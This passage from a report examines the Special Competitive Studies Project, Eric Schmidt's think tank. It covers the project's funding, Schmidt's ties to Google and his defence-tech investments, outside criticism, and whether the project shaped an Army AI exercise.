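SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) says the organisation aims to recommend ways to strengthen American competitiveness as AI reshapes security, the economy and society. It describes SCSP as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* reports that the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation paid for the project at its launch, and that Schmidt was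 committing his own money. SCSP took over staff from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Schmidt had chaired.

Schmidt was chief executive or executive chairman of Google or its parent company, Alphabet, from 2001 to 2017, and a technical adviser until 2020. Google took part in the April exercise. In a disclosure to Congress, Schmidt (2023) reported "numerous investments" and positions with companies including SandboxAQ, which develops AI and quantum technology, and Rebellion Defense, which makes software for the military. Neither is among the twelve companies that officials named, and Schmidt's interests may have changed since.

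The Tech Transparency Project, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes SCSP in *Working the Refs* as a sign of Schmidt's "growing influence operation" in Washington. That criticism dates from soon after SCSP's launch and is not about the Army's exercise. The three main accounts of the exercise do not mention Schmidt, whether the Army paid SCSP, or who chose the companies.

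SCSP's stated purpose is probably more relevant than its funding, which is not evidence that it tilted the scenario towards anyone's products. SCSP was founded to help the United States compete in AI, so it is more likely to ask how the Army can adopt agents faster than whether it should. The Army had the same aim, so SCSP did not need to push it.
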